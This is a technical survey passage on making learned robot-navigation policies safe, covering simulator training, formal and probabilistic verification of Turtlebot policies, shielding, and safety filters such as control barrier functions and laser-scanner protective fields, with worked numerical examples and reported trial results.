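The policy from the unmodified simulator oversteered because it had been trained without delays. Adding delays, acceleration limits and a limited detection range to the simulator halved the number of warnings in the corridor, and training on the robot eliminated them. People were the main reason to train outside the simulator, but the evidence about them is weaker. The difference between 0.3 and 0.5 warnings per loop is smaller than the variation between runs, and everyone involved already knew the robot.

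Honda and colleagues allowed their one-tenth-scale car to collide while it learned on a track lined with flexible hoses. A recovery controller, limited to 1 m/s, freed the car after collisions, so people only had to place it on the track and change its batteries. In simulation, recovery took 10–22% of the driving time during training.

The physical car learned to lap its first course at an average of 2 m/s. On a second course, after further training, it covered an average of 20.5 m per test run, about half a lap. The method assumes that the car can recover from every collision. This assumption is reasonable for a toy-sized car between soft walls but not for a delivery robot among people.

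A third option is to use a real robot and virtual people. In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) had a wheeled rover drive through an empty 6 by 9 m area while a computer simulated five pedestrians. This setup included the robot's real motion and delays without any risk of injuring people.

Training also limited the rover to trying commands that its original policy could already produce. That policy was a diffusion model, which turns random numbers into a movement command. Training left this model unchanged and taught a second network which numbers to feed into it. Over 500 episodes, the rover learned to pass pedestrians on a chosen side while its success rate stayed close to the original level. A competing method that added learned corrections to the original commands earned more reward, but its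 success rate dropped substantially while it learned one of the two passing rules.

This protection depends on a good original policy, since the rover can't learn a manoeuvre that the policy never produces. Nagahisa and colleagues have not yet trained the rover among real pedestrians, where it would also have to cope with missed detections and errors in estimating its own position.

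## Checking the trained network by formal verification

Tests in a simulator or on a physical robot cover only the situations the robot meets. Formal verification analyzes the network without running the robot, to check whether any sensor readings within stated ranges can make it choose a forbidden action. Because a trained network is a fixed formula, software can analyze all of the infinitely many combinations of readings in those ranges at once.

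### How a verifier searches for a forbidden action

The designer gives the verifier a safety property, and the verifier searches for a counterexample, meaning an input within the property's ranges for which the network chooses the forbidden action. If it finds one, the network violates the property, and the verifier returns SAT (for "satisfiable") with that input. If it proves that no counterexample exists, it returns UNSAT, and the network obeys the property throughout those ranges. The verifier may also run out of time before reaching either result.

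Amir and colleagues wrote such properties for their Turtlebot 3, whose seven lidar beams are 30 degrees apart. The robot could drive forward 5 cm, turn left 30 degrees or turn right 30 degrees. Their property for an obstacle straight ahead reads:

| Part of the property | Value |
|---|---|
| Front beam | 0.135 to 0.185 m |
| Each of the other six beams | 0.2 to 1 m |
| Direction of the goal | Any |
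| Distance to the goal | 0.2 to 1, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Forbidden action | Drive forward |

The front range starts at 0.135 m because the scanner sits in the middle of the robot and the body keeps obstacles at least that far away. If an obstacle ahead is within 0.185 m, driving forward leads to a collision within two steps. The distances along the other beams leave enough room for the robot to turn safely instead. Two similar properties cover an obstacle 30 degrees to the left or right of the front beam.

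Many verifiers begin by calculating bounds on the network's outputs. Suppose a tiny network receives a front reading x between 0 and 0.2. It gives driving forward a score of 2x and turning a score of x + 0.35, and the robot takes the action with the higher score. Over the whole range, the forward score is at most 0.4 and the turning score is at least 0.35. These bounds overlap, so they do not settle the question. The verifier then splits the range in two:

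- For x from 0 to 0.1, the forward score is at most 0.2 and the turning score at least 0.35.
- For x from 0.1 to 0.2, the forward score is at most 0.4 and the turning score at least 0.45.

Turning wins in both halves, so the answer is UNSAT.

Real networks also contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Once the verifier fixes which units output zero, the rest of the calculation is linear, and a standard solver can check it exactly. The network in the Turtlebot study has 32 such units, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Bounds rule out most of them early, but in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the number of units.

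### The 780 Turtlebot policies

Amir and colleagues trained their policies with PPO, the DQN variant DDQN, and Reinforce, an older algorithm that adjusts the policy directly towards actions that led to high returns. For each algorithm they used 52 random seeds and saved each policy at five stages of training, which gave 260 policies per algorithm and 780 in all. Every policy had a success rate of at least 96% in training, so success rate, the usual measure, was no basis for choosing among them.

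They then checked each policy against three collision properties and three properties about endless turning. Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property. Only two passed all six checks, both trained with PPO. The table shows how many policies violated each property. For the full circles, it counts only the checks that finished.

| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
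| Drives into an obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Drives into an obstacle at front left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Drives into an obstacle at front right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| At least one of these collisions | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Turns right and left forever | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Circles left forever | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Circles right forever | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

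PPO produced the fewest collision violations, but its policies were more likely than Reinforce policies to turn back and forth. Amir and colleagues conclude that PPO policies cope better with unusual inputs, not that they navigate better in general.

Further training sometimes made a policy violate a circling property it had previously satisfied. This happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. A designer therefore has to verify the exact version of the network that will run on the robot.

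The counts also depend on a margin that the researchers set. The verifier reported a violation only if the forbidden action's score beat the others by more than this margin, which was larger than the lead in about three quarters of the network's ordinary decisions. A policy would therefore pass even if it chose to drive into an obstacle, as long as that action led by less than the margin. More than 752 policies could be faulty, and the two that passed might still break a rule.

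### Checking several steps at once

A collision takes only one bad decision, but a loop takes several, and the verifier has to know how each decision changes the next readings. Without a map, this is difficult to express. Amir and colleagues solved the problem by making the robot's turning angle equal to the angle between its beams. When the robot turns right by 30 degrees, each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before. If the readings from left to right were

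l₁, l₂, l₃, l₄, l₅, l₆, l₇

they become

l₂, l₃, l₄, l₅, l₆, l₇, l₈

and only l₈ is new. The goal's direction also shifts by 30 degrees, while its distance stays the same.

To find back-and-forth turning, the verifier searches for readings that make the network turn right and then, once the turn has shifted the readings, turn left. The left turn brings the robot back to where it started, with the same readings. Because the researchers made every policy deterministic, the robot would then repeat the two turns forever. To check for turning in a full circle, the verifier has to analyse 12 linked copies of the network, one for each 30-degree turn.

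One-step checks usually took seconds, two-step checks took minutes and 12-step checks took hours. About 10% of all checks reached the 12-hour limit, all of them 12-step checks. More than half of the checks for circling in DDQN policies did not finish, so the share of these policies that circle is uncertain.

### Measuring caution

A policy can satisfy every collision property by never driving forward, so Amir and colleagues also measured what they call bravery. They used the verifier to find the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which the policy may still drive forward when it is safe to do so. A binary search between 0.18 m and 1 m found this distance to within 1 cm, and the bravery score is the inverse of the distance.

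Two policies passed every check. The first would drive forward with an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 m away, while the second never did so with an obstacle closer than 0.88 m. If a goal lies 0.3 m in front of a wall, the second policy would stop more than half a metre short of the goal on a head-on approach. The first policy is probably the better choice, since 0.42 m is still far more than the 0.185 m at which driving forward becomes dangerous.

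### Comparison with gradient attacks

A gradient attack is a faster way to look for counterexamples. It starts from one input, calculates which small change would most increase the forbidden action's score, makes that change and repeats. Amir and colleagues ran a 40-step attack for each policy and collision property. The attack found 1,421 violations, while the verifier found 2,126. The attack did best on Reinforce policies, where it found 88% of the violations, compared with 53% for DDQN and 58% for PPO.

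Each attack started only from the centre of the permitted ranges, so attacks from many starting points would probably have found more violations. But an attack cannot prove that a policy obeys a rule, because a violation may exist where the attack did not search.

The researchers also ran policies on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that the ones flagged by the verifier behaved badly. They do not report how many policies or runs they tried, so the trials show that these faults can occur on a real robot, but not how often.

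### How likely is a violation in use?

A SAT answer means that at least one bad input exists, but the robot may never encounter it, so the result does not show that 96% of these policies are dangerous. The collision properties apply only when an obstacle is within 18.5 cm of the scanner, and a robot whose policy turns it away earlier seldom gets that close. The verifier also checks every combination of readings in the ranges, including some that real rooms rarely produce.

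A policy could also pass all three collision checks and still drive into a wall. Suppose the robot faces a flat wall 15 cm from its scanner. The beams on either side of the front beam read 15/cos 30°, or 17.3 cm. This is below their lower limit of 20 cm, so none of the three properties covers this situation, which is common indoors.

The violation rate gives more information than a yes-or-no answer. The verifier calculates it by splitting the input ranges into small boxes and adding up the volume of the unsafe ones. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) framed this as a counting problem, and an exact count is even harder to compute than a SAT or UNSAT answer.

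The violation rate gives equal weight to all inputs in the ranges being checked. Suppose a policy has a rate of 2% and the robot's readings fall within those ranges at one step in 1,000. If those readings are spread evenly, the robot makes a forbidden choice once in 50,000 steps, or about once in 250 runs of 200 steps. It makes one about every ten runs if half of those readings fall in the faulty 2%, perhaps because doorways produce such readings, and never makes one if none do.

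In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) compared violation rates with actual collisions. They trained five policies with PPO for a simulated TurtleBot with 15 lidar beams. They tested each policy first from ordinary starting positions, then from situations close to the violating inputs the verifier had found.

| Policy | Violation rate | Collisions, ordinary starts | Collisions, starts near a violation |
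|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 2% | 23% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 1% | 17% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 2% | 21% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 1% | 19% |

Collisions were about ten to twenty times as common near a violation, so the verifier had found real weaknesses. Still, the robot avoided a collision near a violation about four times in five. The violation rate did not predict collisions in ordinary use, since the second policy had a higher rate than the first but did not have more collisions.

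The researchers then started the other four policies near the first policy's violating inputs, and these policies collided in only 1–3% of runs. The situations were therefore not especially difficult in themselves. Each network had its own weak spots, even though all five had the same training set-up.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct method, which takes a probability distribution over the inputs and calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits on the chance of a safe output. For a mobile robot, the hard part is finding that distribution, because it depends on the building and on where the policy steers the robot.

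### Mapping safe regions by sampling

A designer who wants to repair or supervise a policy needs to know where its faults lie. Listing every safe region exactly is too slow for all but the smallest networks. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, therefore developed ε-ProVe, which replaces proof with sampling, a technique called probabilistic enumeration:

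1. The program draws 3,500 random inputs from a region and runs them through the network.
2. If all the outputs obey the rule, it marks the region safe. If all of them break it, it marks the region unsafe.
3. If the results are mixed, it splits the region in half and repeats the process for each half.
4. It stops splitting at a set minimum size and leaves any region that is still mixed off the list of safe ones.

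If more than 0.5% of a region is unsafe, the chance that 3,500 random inputs all miss the unsafe part is less than 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 40 million. Even with 10,000 regions, the chance of making this mistake in any of them is below 0.1%. This gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of every region the program marks safe is safe. The remaining 0.5% could still contain readings that the robot meets often.

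Marzari and colleagues tried the method on navigation networks with 22 inputs and two layers of 64 units. For one network, the method found 545 safe regions in 61 seconds, covering 64.7% of the property's ranges. An estimate from a million samples put the safe share at 67.6%, so the method missed little of the safe area. For another network, the method marked the whole range safe in 0.4 seconds, and a formal verifier confirmed this. For a much smaller network with two inputs, the method took 0.4 seconds, while an exact count took almost four hours.

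*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) uses such regions to build a layer that corrects the policy's commands. On a physical TurtleBot3, the layer reduced the collision rate from 24.9% to zero over ten routes and raised the success rate from 72.7% to 100%. The layer also keeps the robot away from every obstacle its sensors detect, so it is unclear from these trials how much the mapped regions contributed.

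*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) argues for describing unsafe regions as compactly as possible, because compact descriptions are easier for people to interpret and make the regions easier to avoid during use.

### Shielding only the unverified regions

A shield is a safety filter that checks each command against a set of rules and replaces any command that breaks them. It normally runs at every step, even though it seldom has to intervene. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use verification to decide when it can stay off:

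1. ε-ProVe divides the input space into regions that are probably safe and regions that may be unsafe.
2. A formal verifier checks the probably safe regions and reclassifies any in which it finds a counterexample.
3. The program merges neighbouring unsafe regions, because there can be about 60,000 of them and searching a long list at every step is slow. Merging may include some safe inputs, which only makes the shield run more often than necessary.
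4. While the robot runs, the program looks up the current input and activates the shield only if it lies in an unsafe region.

The tests covered a simple simulated task called Particle World and mapless navigation, with five policies for each. The Particle World policies had no collisions in 100 trials, but the verifier found a counterexample for each policy.

| Task | Slowdown with the shield always on | Slowdown with the guided shield | Share of steps with the guided shield on |
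|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 times | 13–22 times | 29–45% |
| Mapless navigation | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times | 1–62% |

The slowdown is measured against the computing time of the policy alone. In mapless navigation, the benefit varied widely among the five policies. Three needed the shield in less than 4% of steps, and the other two in more than half.

The researchers skipped the formal check for mapless navigation to save time, so those policies have only the probabilistic guarantee from sampling. In Particle World, the formal check took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors. The shield also needs a model of how the robot moves, and it enforces only the rules the designer wrote.

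### What verification leaves out

The properties in these studies describe obstacles at one moment. They do not cover a person who steps in front of the robot, because the verifier would need a model of how people move. Amir and colleagues leave moving obstacles and policies with memory to future work. Policies with memory are harder to verify because their choices depend on stored values as well as current readings, so a property has to state which stored values are possible.

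Verification also checks only how the network responds to its sensor readings, so a network can satisfy every collision property and still steer the robot into a glass door or a chair leg that the lidar misses. At a distance of 18.5 cm, beams 30 degrees apart leave a gap of almost 10 cm between them.

Larger networks take longer to verify and may also have more faults. In Corsi and colleagues' study of violating inputs, the average violation rate in mapless navigation rose from 1.7% for networks with two layers of 32 units to 4.6% for networks with six layers of 256. Both are reasons to keep a policy small if it will be verified. Amir and colleagues reduced their layers to 16 units, from 64 in an earlier design, and found that the policies performed about as well.

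Newer verifiers can check larger networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics card to calculate bounds on the network's outputs and splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose. It supports image-processing layers, recurrent networks and transformers. Two other entrants, CORA and NNV, can also analyse a network together with a model of the machine it controls, for example to check that a car keeps a safe distance over time.

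These advances do not remove the worst case. Many competition problems concern small changes to a single input, such as one image, while a collision property covers wide ranges of many sensor readings. NNV's faster method for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees.

He and colleagues avoided wide input ranges by checking their navigation policies only at situations the robot had actually visited. They limited the hidden layers to 26 units to make this feasible. For each situation, the software calculated guaranteed limits on the speed and turning rate that the network could command if every input were wrong by up to 0.01. It then simulated nine commands within those limits for one control step and counted the situation as safe if none caused a collision. This does not prove that the situation is safe, because the nine commands are only a sample of those the network could give.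 Each situation took 2.5 seconds to check, which is far too slow to run while the robot drives.

Their own policy, VIA, had the highest share of safe situations in simulation, 99.1%. The ranking of the other methods did not match their collision rates. For example, TD3 scored 98.4%, slightly above RCPO's 97.4%, although it collided almost four times as often. In the physical trials, VIA's share of safe situations was 99.2%, even though its collision rate rose to 8.0%. This may be because the check covers small input errors over a single step, while a physical robot also has delays in carrying out commands, and their effects can build up over many steps. A typical run contained about 90 situations, so even a 99% share leaves about one unsafe situation per run.

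## Filtering unsafe commands while the robot runs

A safety filter is a separate module between the policy and the motors that checks the velocities the policy proposes. If a velocity meets the filter's conditions, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest velocity that meets them or stops the robot. Most filters check every command, but verification-guided shielding, described in the previous section, skips the check where analysis has already shown the policy to be safe.

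A designer can add a filter to any policy because the filter doesn't depend on how the policy works. It needs information about nearby obstacles and a rule for which velocities are safe. Common rules are based on velocity obstacles, control barrier functions or the protective fields of industrial laser scanners.

### Velocity obstacles in NavRL

Xie and Dames used velocity obstacles, the velocities that would lead to a collision, to design a reward. Xu and colleagues used them in NavRL to correct commands during flight. Their filter rules out only velocities that would cause a collision within a set time, so the drone can still fly slowly towards a distant wall. It also adds a user-chosen safety distance to the combined size of the drone and the obstacle.

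Suppose a post stands 2 m ahead, and the radii of the robot and the post plus the safety distance add up to 0.6 m. The post then blocks directions up to 17.5 degrees on either side. If the policy proposes 1 m/s at 10 degrees to the left of the post, the robot would enter the safety zone in about 1.5 seconds. The filter has to act because this is within its time limit of two seconds. The closest permitted velocity is 0.99 m/s at 17.5 degrees to the left, so the robot turns slightly and hardly slows down.

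With several obstacles, the filter finds the smallest change ΔVᵢ that would avoid each one. It then requires the final velocity to lie at least that far in the direction of the change. For a stationary obstacle, the condition is

(V_safe − V_policy − ΔVᵢ) · ΔVᵢ ≥ 0

The filter picks the velocity closest to the policy's proposal from those that satisfy every condition and the drone's speed limits. This took 16 milliseconds on the drone's own computer. But each condition rules out some safe velocities. In the example, the condition rules out passing the post on the right, even though that side is free. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can be too conservative among many obstacles, but argue that this matters little because the policy seldom needs correcting.

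They ran the same policy in Gazebo with and without the filter, 20 times in each type of environment. The table shows average collisions per run, with the conventional planner ViGO for comparison.

| Obstacles | Policy alone | Policy with filter | ViGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Moving | 2.70 | 0.85 | 3.15 |
| Both | 4.60 | 2.10 | 4.40 |

The filter prevented about two thirds of collisions among moving obstacles. Among stationary ones, collisions fell only from 19 to 13, which could be chance. In the mixed environment, the policy alone did slightly worse than ViGO, so NavRL's advantage there came from the filter. Xu and colleagues made these environments much harder than real ones, which partly explains why collisions remained so common. They report only collisions, so it is unknown whether the filter made runs slower or left more of them unfinished.

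### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the safety limit. The filter restricts how fast h may fall, and the restriction tightens as the robot approaches the limit. If the robot must stay at least 0.3 m from a wall at distance d, the designer can use

h = d − 0.3

and require that

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a constant that sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. A robot driving straight at the wall at speed v reduces d by v metres every second, so the rate of change of h is −v. The condition becomes −v ≥ −α(d − 0.3), or

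v ≤ α(d − 0.3)

With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 0.8 m away and at up to 0.1 m/s when it is 0.4 m away. At 0.3 m it must stop approaching. The condition limits only the speed towards the wall. If a robot that can move in any direction is 0.8 m from the wall and proposes moving at 0.8 m/s towards it and 0.4 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.5 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

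*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) gives a short formula for this correction when there is only one condition, so the filter doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. The paper also analyses the effect of updating commands at intervals instead of continuously. For a flat wall, the margin h after each step is at least 1 − αΔt times its previous value, where Δt is the interval. With α = 1 and an interval of 0.1 s, a margin of 0.5 m shrinks to no less than 0.45 m. But with α = 6 and an interval of 0.2 s, the filter would permit 3 m/s at 0.8 m from the wall. The robot would travel 0.6 m before the next update and end up 0.2 m from the wall, inside the forbidden zone.

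The speed limit also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. To follow the limit exactly, the robot has to slow down at α²(d − 0.3), which is 0.5 m/s² in the example with α = 1. A heavily loaded robot that can brake at only 0.2 m/s² would need 0.5²/(2 × 0.2), or 0.625 m, to stop from 0.5 m/s, but it has only 0.5 m of margin. It would stop 17.5 cm from the wall, even though its speed was within the limit when it began to brake.

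A stricter condition subtracts the braking distance from the margin:

h = d − 0.3 − v²/2a

where a is the strongest deceleration the robot can achieve. Keeping this h above zero requires v ≤ √(2a(d − 0.3)), which lowers the permitted speed at 0.8 m from 0.5 to 0.45 m/s. Including a delay of 0.14 s, as in the stopping-distance formula, lowers it to 0.42 m/s. The filter also has to control braking directly, because a robot at this limit must brake as hard as it can.

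Another approach is to predict several steps ahead, as Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) did with a small drone in *Safety Filtering While Training*. At each step, their filter uses a model of the drone to look for a series of feasible commands that keeps the drone within its limits and ends in a known safe region. In simulation, it looked 0.4 s ahead. Unlike a barrier function, this method doesn't require the designer to describe the whole set of safe situations explicitly. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also note that barrier functions don't by themselves guarantee commands within the machine's limits. However, predictive filters usually need more computation during flight than barrier functions do.

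### Protective fields

Many industrial robots carry a safety-rated laser scanner that can stop them independently of the navigation software. The scanner monitors an area around the robot called the protective field. According to SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016), the scanner switches off its safety outputs if an object enters this field or the scanner itself has a fault. A safety relay or controller then stops the robot, whatever velocity the policy commands. The scanner doesn't have to recognise the object or predict its path.

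A faster robot needs a longer field. On the factory robots described in MiR Support's *Field switching and Personnel detection*, the scanner switches to larger fields as speed increases, and the fields bend in the direction of a turn. After a stop, the robot waits until the field has been clear for at least two seconds.

In a scanner manual on ManualsHive, the field's length is the stopping distance plus 100 mm and several other supplements. SICK specifies 350 mm if a surface that reflects light straight back to the scanner is nearby, and another 150 mm for vehicles with less than 120 mm of ground clearance, because the scanner detects a person's leg and the foot extends in front of the leg. With all three supplements, a robot that needs 0.39 m to stop from 1 m/s would need a field 0.99 m long. If the result exceeds the scanner's range, another manual on ManualsHive requires a lower speed.

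The protective field must also be wider than the robot. Under SICK's formula, a low robot 35 cm wide needs a field 78 cm wide even without reflective surfaces nearby. In a doorway 80 cm wide, that leaves 1 cm on each side, so a slight steering error would stop the robot. A policy trained without the protective field could keep choosing such doorways. The designer can avoid this by simulating the field during training.

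The scanner also has blind spots. MiR's robots stop for obstacles wider than about 70 mm, so a chair leg 40 mm wide may not trigger a stop. MiR warns that the fields do not account for feet and tells staff to wear safety shoes. Configuration errors are another risk. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015), a study by Germany's statutory accident insurers, found that users often ignored the supplements.

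### What each guarantee assumes

| Assumption | Velocity obstacles | Control barrier functions | Protective field |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot detects the obstacle | Its position, size and velocity are correct | Its distance is correct, and its velocity if it moves | It is wide enough and at scanner height |
| The obstacle moves as expected | It keeps its current velocity | It stands still or moves at the estimated velocity | It does not approach faster than the field allows for |
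| The robot obeys commands | It reaches the new velocity almost immediately | It changes speed or brakes as the formula assumes | Its brakes work as well as when the designer measured them |
| A solution exists | Some velocity satisfies every condition | Some feasible command satisfies every condition | Stopping is safe |

The last assumption can fail even with perfect sensors. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.5 m/s and is 0.8 m away. With α = 1 and a clearance of 0.3 m, the barrier condition limits their combined approach speed to 0.5 m/s, so the robot would have to back away at at least 1 m/s. If it can't, no command satisfies the condition. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) reports that conditions for several robots can also conflict in crowded situations. The designer has to choose a fallback for these cases, such as braking as hard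 as possible, which may not prevent a collision.

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, tested the effect of wrong predictions about a person's motion. They built a barrier filter for a simulated wheeled robot that used the simulator's exact positions, but only for people who had recently been in the camera's view. If a person left the view, the filter assumed that they kept walking at the same velocity. When the researchers added a safety margin for errors in this velocity, the share of runs that ended in a collision with a person fell from 12.1% to 7.3%, while timeouts rose from 12.8% to 14.7%.

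### Freezing, oscillation and shared blind spots

A filter can keep a robot safe and still prevent it from reaching its goal. Suppose the goal is directly behind a wall and the policy always steers straight towards it. The barrier filter lets the robot approach to within 0.3 m of the wall, then holds it there indefinitely. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) proves that similar deadlocks between robots occur at the boundary of the safe set, where any further progress would break a safety condition. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a filter does not account for the task and depends on the original controller for progress.

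Crowds cause a related failure, the freezing robot problem, in which the robot halts or oscillates indefinitely (*Frozone* (2020)). Uncertain predictions are one cause. If a person walks at 1.3 m/s and may turn in any direction, they could be anywhere within 2.6 m after two seconds. A filter that avoids this whole area would treat a 2.5 m wide corridor as blocked. But *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) cites work arguing that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem. People make room for one another, and a robot that doesn't model this cooperation may find no gap.

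Oscillation, also called chattering, occurs when the policy keeps issuing commands that the filter overrides. For example, the policy steers left towards the goal, the filter turns the robot right to avoid a table, and the policy steers left again as soon as the correction ends. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied this on a drone that had to follow a figure of eight extending slightly beyond its permitted area. The filter therefore had to intervene unless the policy had learned to cut the curve short. A policy trained without the filter scored 222 out of 250 for following the path when tested without it, but 200 when tested with it.

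A filter also can't correct an error that it shares with the policy. In NavRL, the policy and the filter use the same detections of moving obstacles. If the detector misses a person, the policy can command the robot to drive ahead and the filter will let the command through. If the system mistakes an approaching person for a stationary obstacle, both overestimate the time left before a collision.

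Suppose the policy and the filter each fail in 5% of encounters with a person. If the failures are independent, both fail together in only 0.25% of encounters, but if the same missed detection causes both, they fail together in 5% and the filter prevents no collisions. A safety scanner with its own wiring provides more independence, but the policy may still use data from the same scanner. The sensor maker Leuze, for example, sells scanners that both guard the robot's path and supply data for navigation. Even two separate lasers can miss the same glass door, so a backup based on ultrasound or contact would protect against more kinds of failure.

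### The same policies on a physical robot

Yoo and colleagues ran the most direct physical comparison. They trained a network to imitate their barrier filter using only recent camera images, the robot's speed and the proposed command. They then tested three navigation policies with and without this camera filter, ten times each in three places, with people walking around. One policy came from reinforcement learning with SAC. Its results were:

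| Place | Success, policy alone | Success, with filter | Collisions, policy alone | Collisions, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Lobby | 20% | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Library | 50% | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Across all three policies, runs with a collision fell from 51 of 90 to 19 of 90, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Timeouts rose from two to nine because the filter slowed the robot in crowded areas. Successful runs still increased from 37 to 62.

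This is good evidence that a filter trained in simulation can work on a physical robot, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers trained a separate filter for each place, using a realistic digital copy of it, so the results don't show how a filter would perform in a new building. Collisions in about one run in five are far too many for a robot that works among people. The policy and the filter also relied on the same forward-facing camera.

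### Training with the filter

A designer can add the filter after training or use it during training too. Adding it afterwards is simpler, and the same filter can work with many policies. But the policy then faces situations it never encountered in training, such as the robot turning right when the policy commands a left turn. Training with the filter lets the policy learn which proposed commands succeed. It can also prevent most crashes during training, which matters if the training uses a physical robot.

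Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that safety filtering need not reduce performance in the long run. Their proof assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes only when a command could put the robot in a situation where it can't be sure of avoiding failure. Such a filter leaves every safe command available, so the best policy trained and used with it earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety rules.

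Real filters are seldom perfect in this sense. NavRL's filter, for instance, forbids some safe velocities, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Oh and colleagues also tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. One predicted whether the car could still stop safely after each command and prevented every violation during training. But it used the simulator to make its predictions, so they were more accurate than a physical robot's would be. The other used a neural network's estimate of safety and reduced violations but didn't eliminate them.

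In the drone experiments, training with the filter and penalising each correction raised the score with the filter on from 200 to 214, and the commands changed about half as abruptly. Each training step in simulation took about five times as long, but policies trained with the filter reached 80% of their final score in about a tenth of the steps. They passed a score of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps, which still took longer overall because each step was slower. In five flights with a physical drone, the average score rose from 264 to 316 out of 375. A policy trained without the filter, but with an ordinary penalty for breaking the limits, reached 312, so a designer can get most of the benefit without the slower training steps.

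A policy can also come to depend on the filter. When the researchers switched off the filter in simulation, the score of the policy trained with it fell from 214 to 31. With a correction penalty ten times as large, the score stayed at 211, but the drone still sometimes broke its limits. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore uses the same filter during and after training, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

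### CBF-RL and the case for keeping the filter

Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL to produce policies that can work without a filter. During training, a barrier filter corrects unsafe commands, and the policy loses reward for proposing them. The penalty depends on how far the proposed command violates the barrier condition and how much the filter changes it. In the wall example, with α = 1 and the robot 0.8 m away, a command of 0.8 m/s exceeds the limit by 0.3 m/s. With the weights from their simulated navigation task, the penalty would be about 60 units of reward per step, three times the largest possible progress reward.

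They tested the policies in 1,000 random simulated environments:

| Training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy with no safety training. Its unsafe proposals had never led to a crash or a penalty, so training had not discouraged them. The penalty accounts for most of the ability to drive without a filter. Adding the filter to the penalty raised success by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the difference grew to about four points (91.7% against 87.6%). The filter also sped up learning and prevented safety violations during training.

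Yang and colleagues then trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and ran them without a filter. The physical robot avoided obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them, and it also climbed stairs. They do not report the number of trials or a comparison with the filter on, so these demonstrations do not show that the filter was unnecessary.

They remove the filter because it uses computing time and because errors in the estimated positions of the robot and obstacles can make it intervene wrongly. Computing time is a weak objection for a wheeled robot, since Yoo and colleagues' camera filter took 9.2 milliseconds per command on the robot's computer. Position errors are a stronger objection, because the filter in the simulated tests worked with exact positions and may help less on a physical robot.

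Even so, the same policy failed in 7.3% of simulated runs without the filter and in 1.0% with it. Noisy positions also affect the policy, so removing the filter does not solve that problem. For a robot among people, the better choice is to train with both the filter and the penalty, then keep the filter on. The policy will rarely need correcting, so the filter will add little time, and it can still catch some remaining errors. A protective field with its own sensor can cover some cases in which the filter receives wrong data.

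## What trials on physical robots show about transferred safety

SEA-Nav, Chen and colleagues' navigation system for four-legged robots, reached its goal in 39 of 40 physical runs but collided in five, so at least four runs included both a collision and an arrival. The success rate is 98% if every arrival counts, but at most 88% if only collision-free arrivals do. A policy moved to a physical robot can still reach its goals while becoming worse at avoiding obstacles, so a success rate can't replace a count of collisions.

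To judge how much safety transferred, a reader needs to know how many runs the physical robot made and how many included a collision. Comparing this collision rate with the rate in simulation shows what changed, and a baseline's results on the same test show whether the test was difficult. The reader also needs to know whether a safety filter was on, because if it was, the results describe the policy and the filter together.

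### Trials with counted collisions

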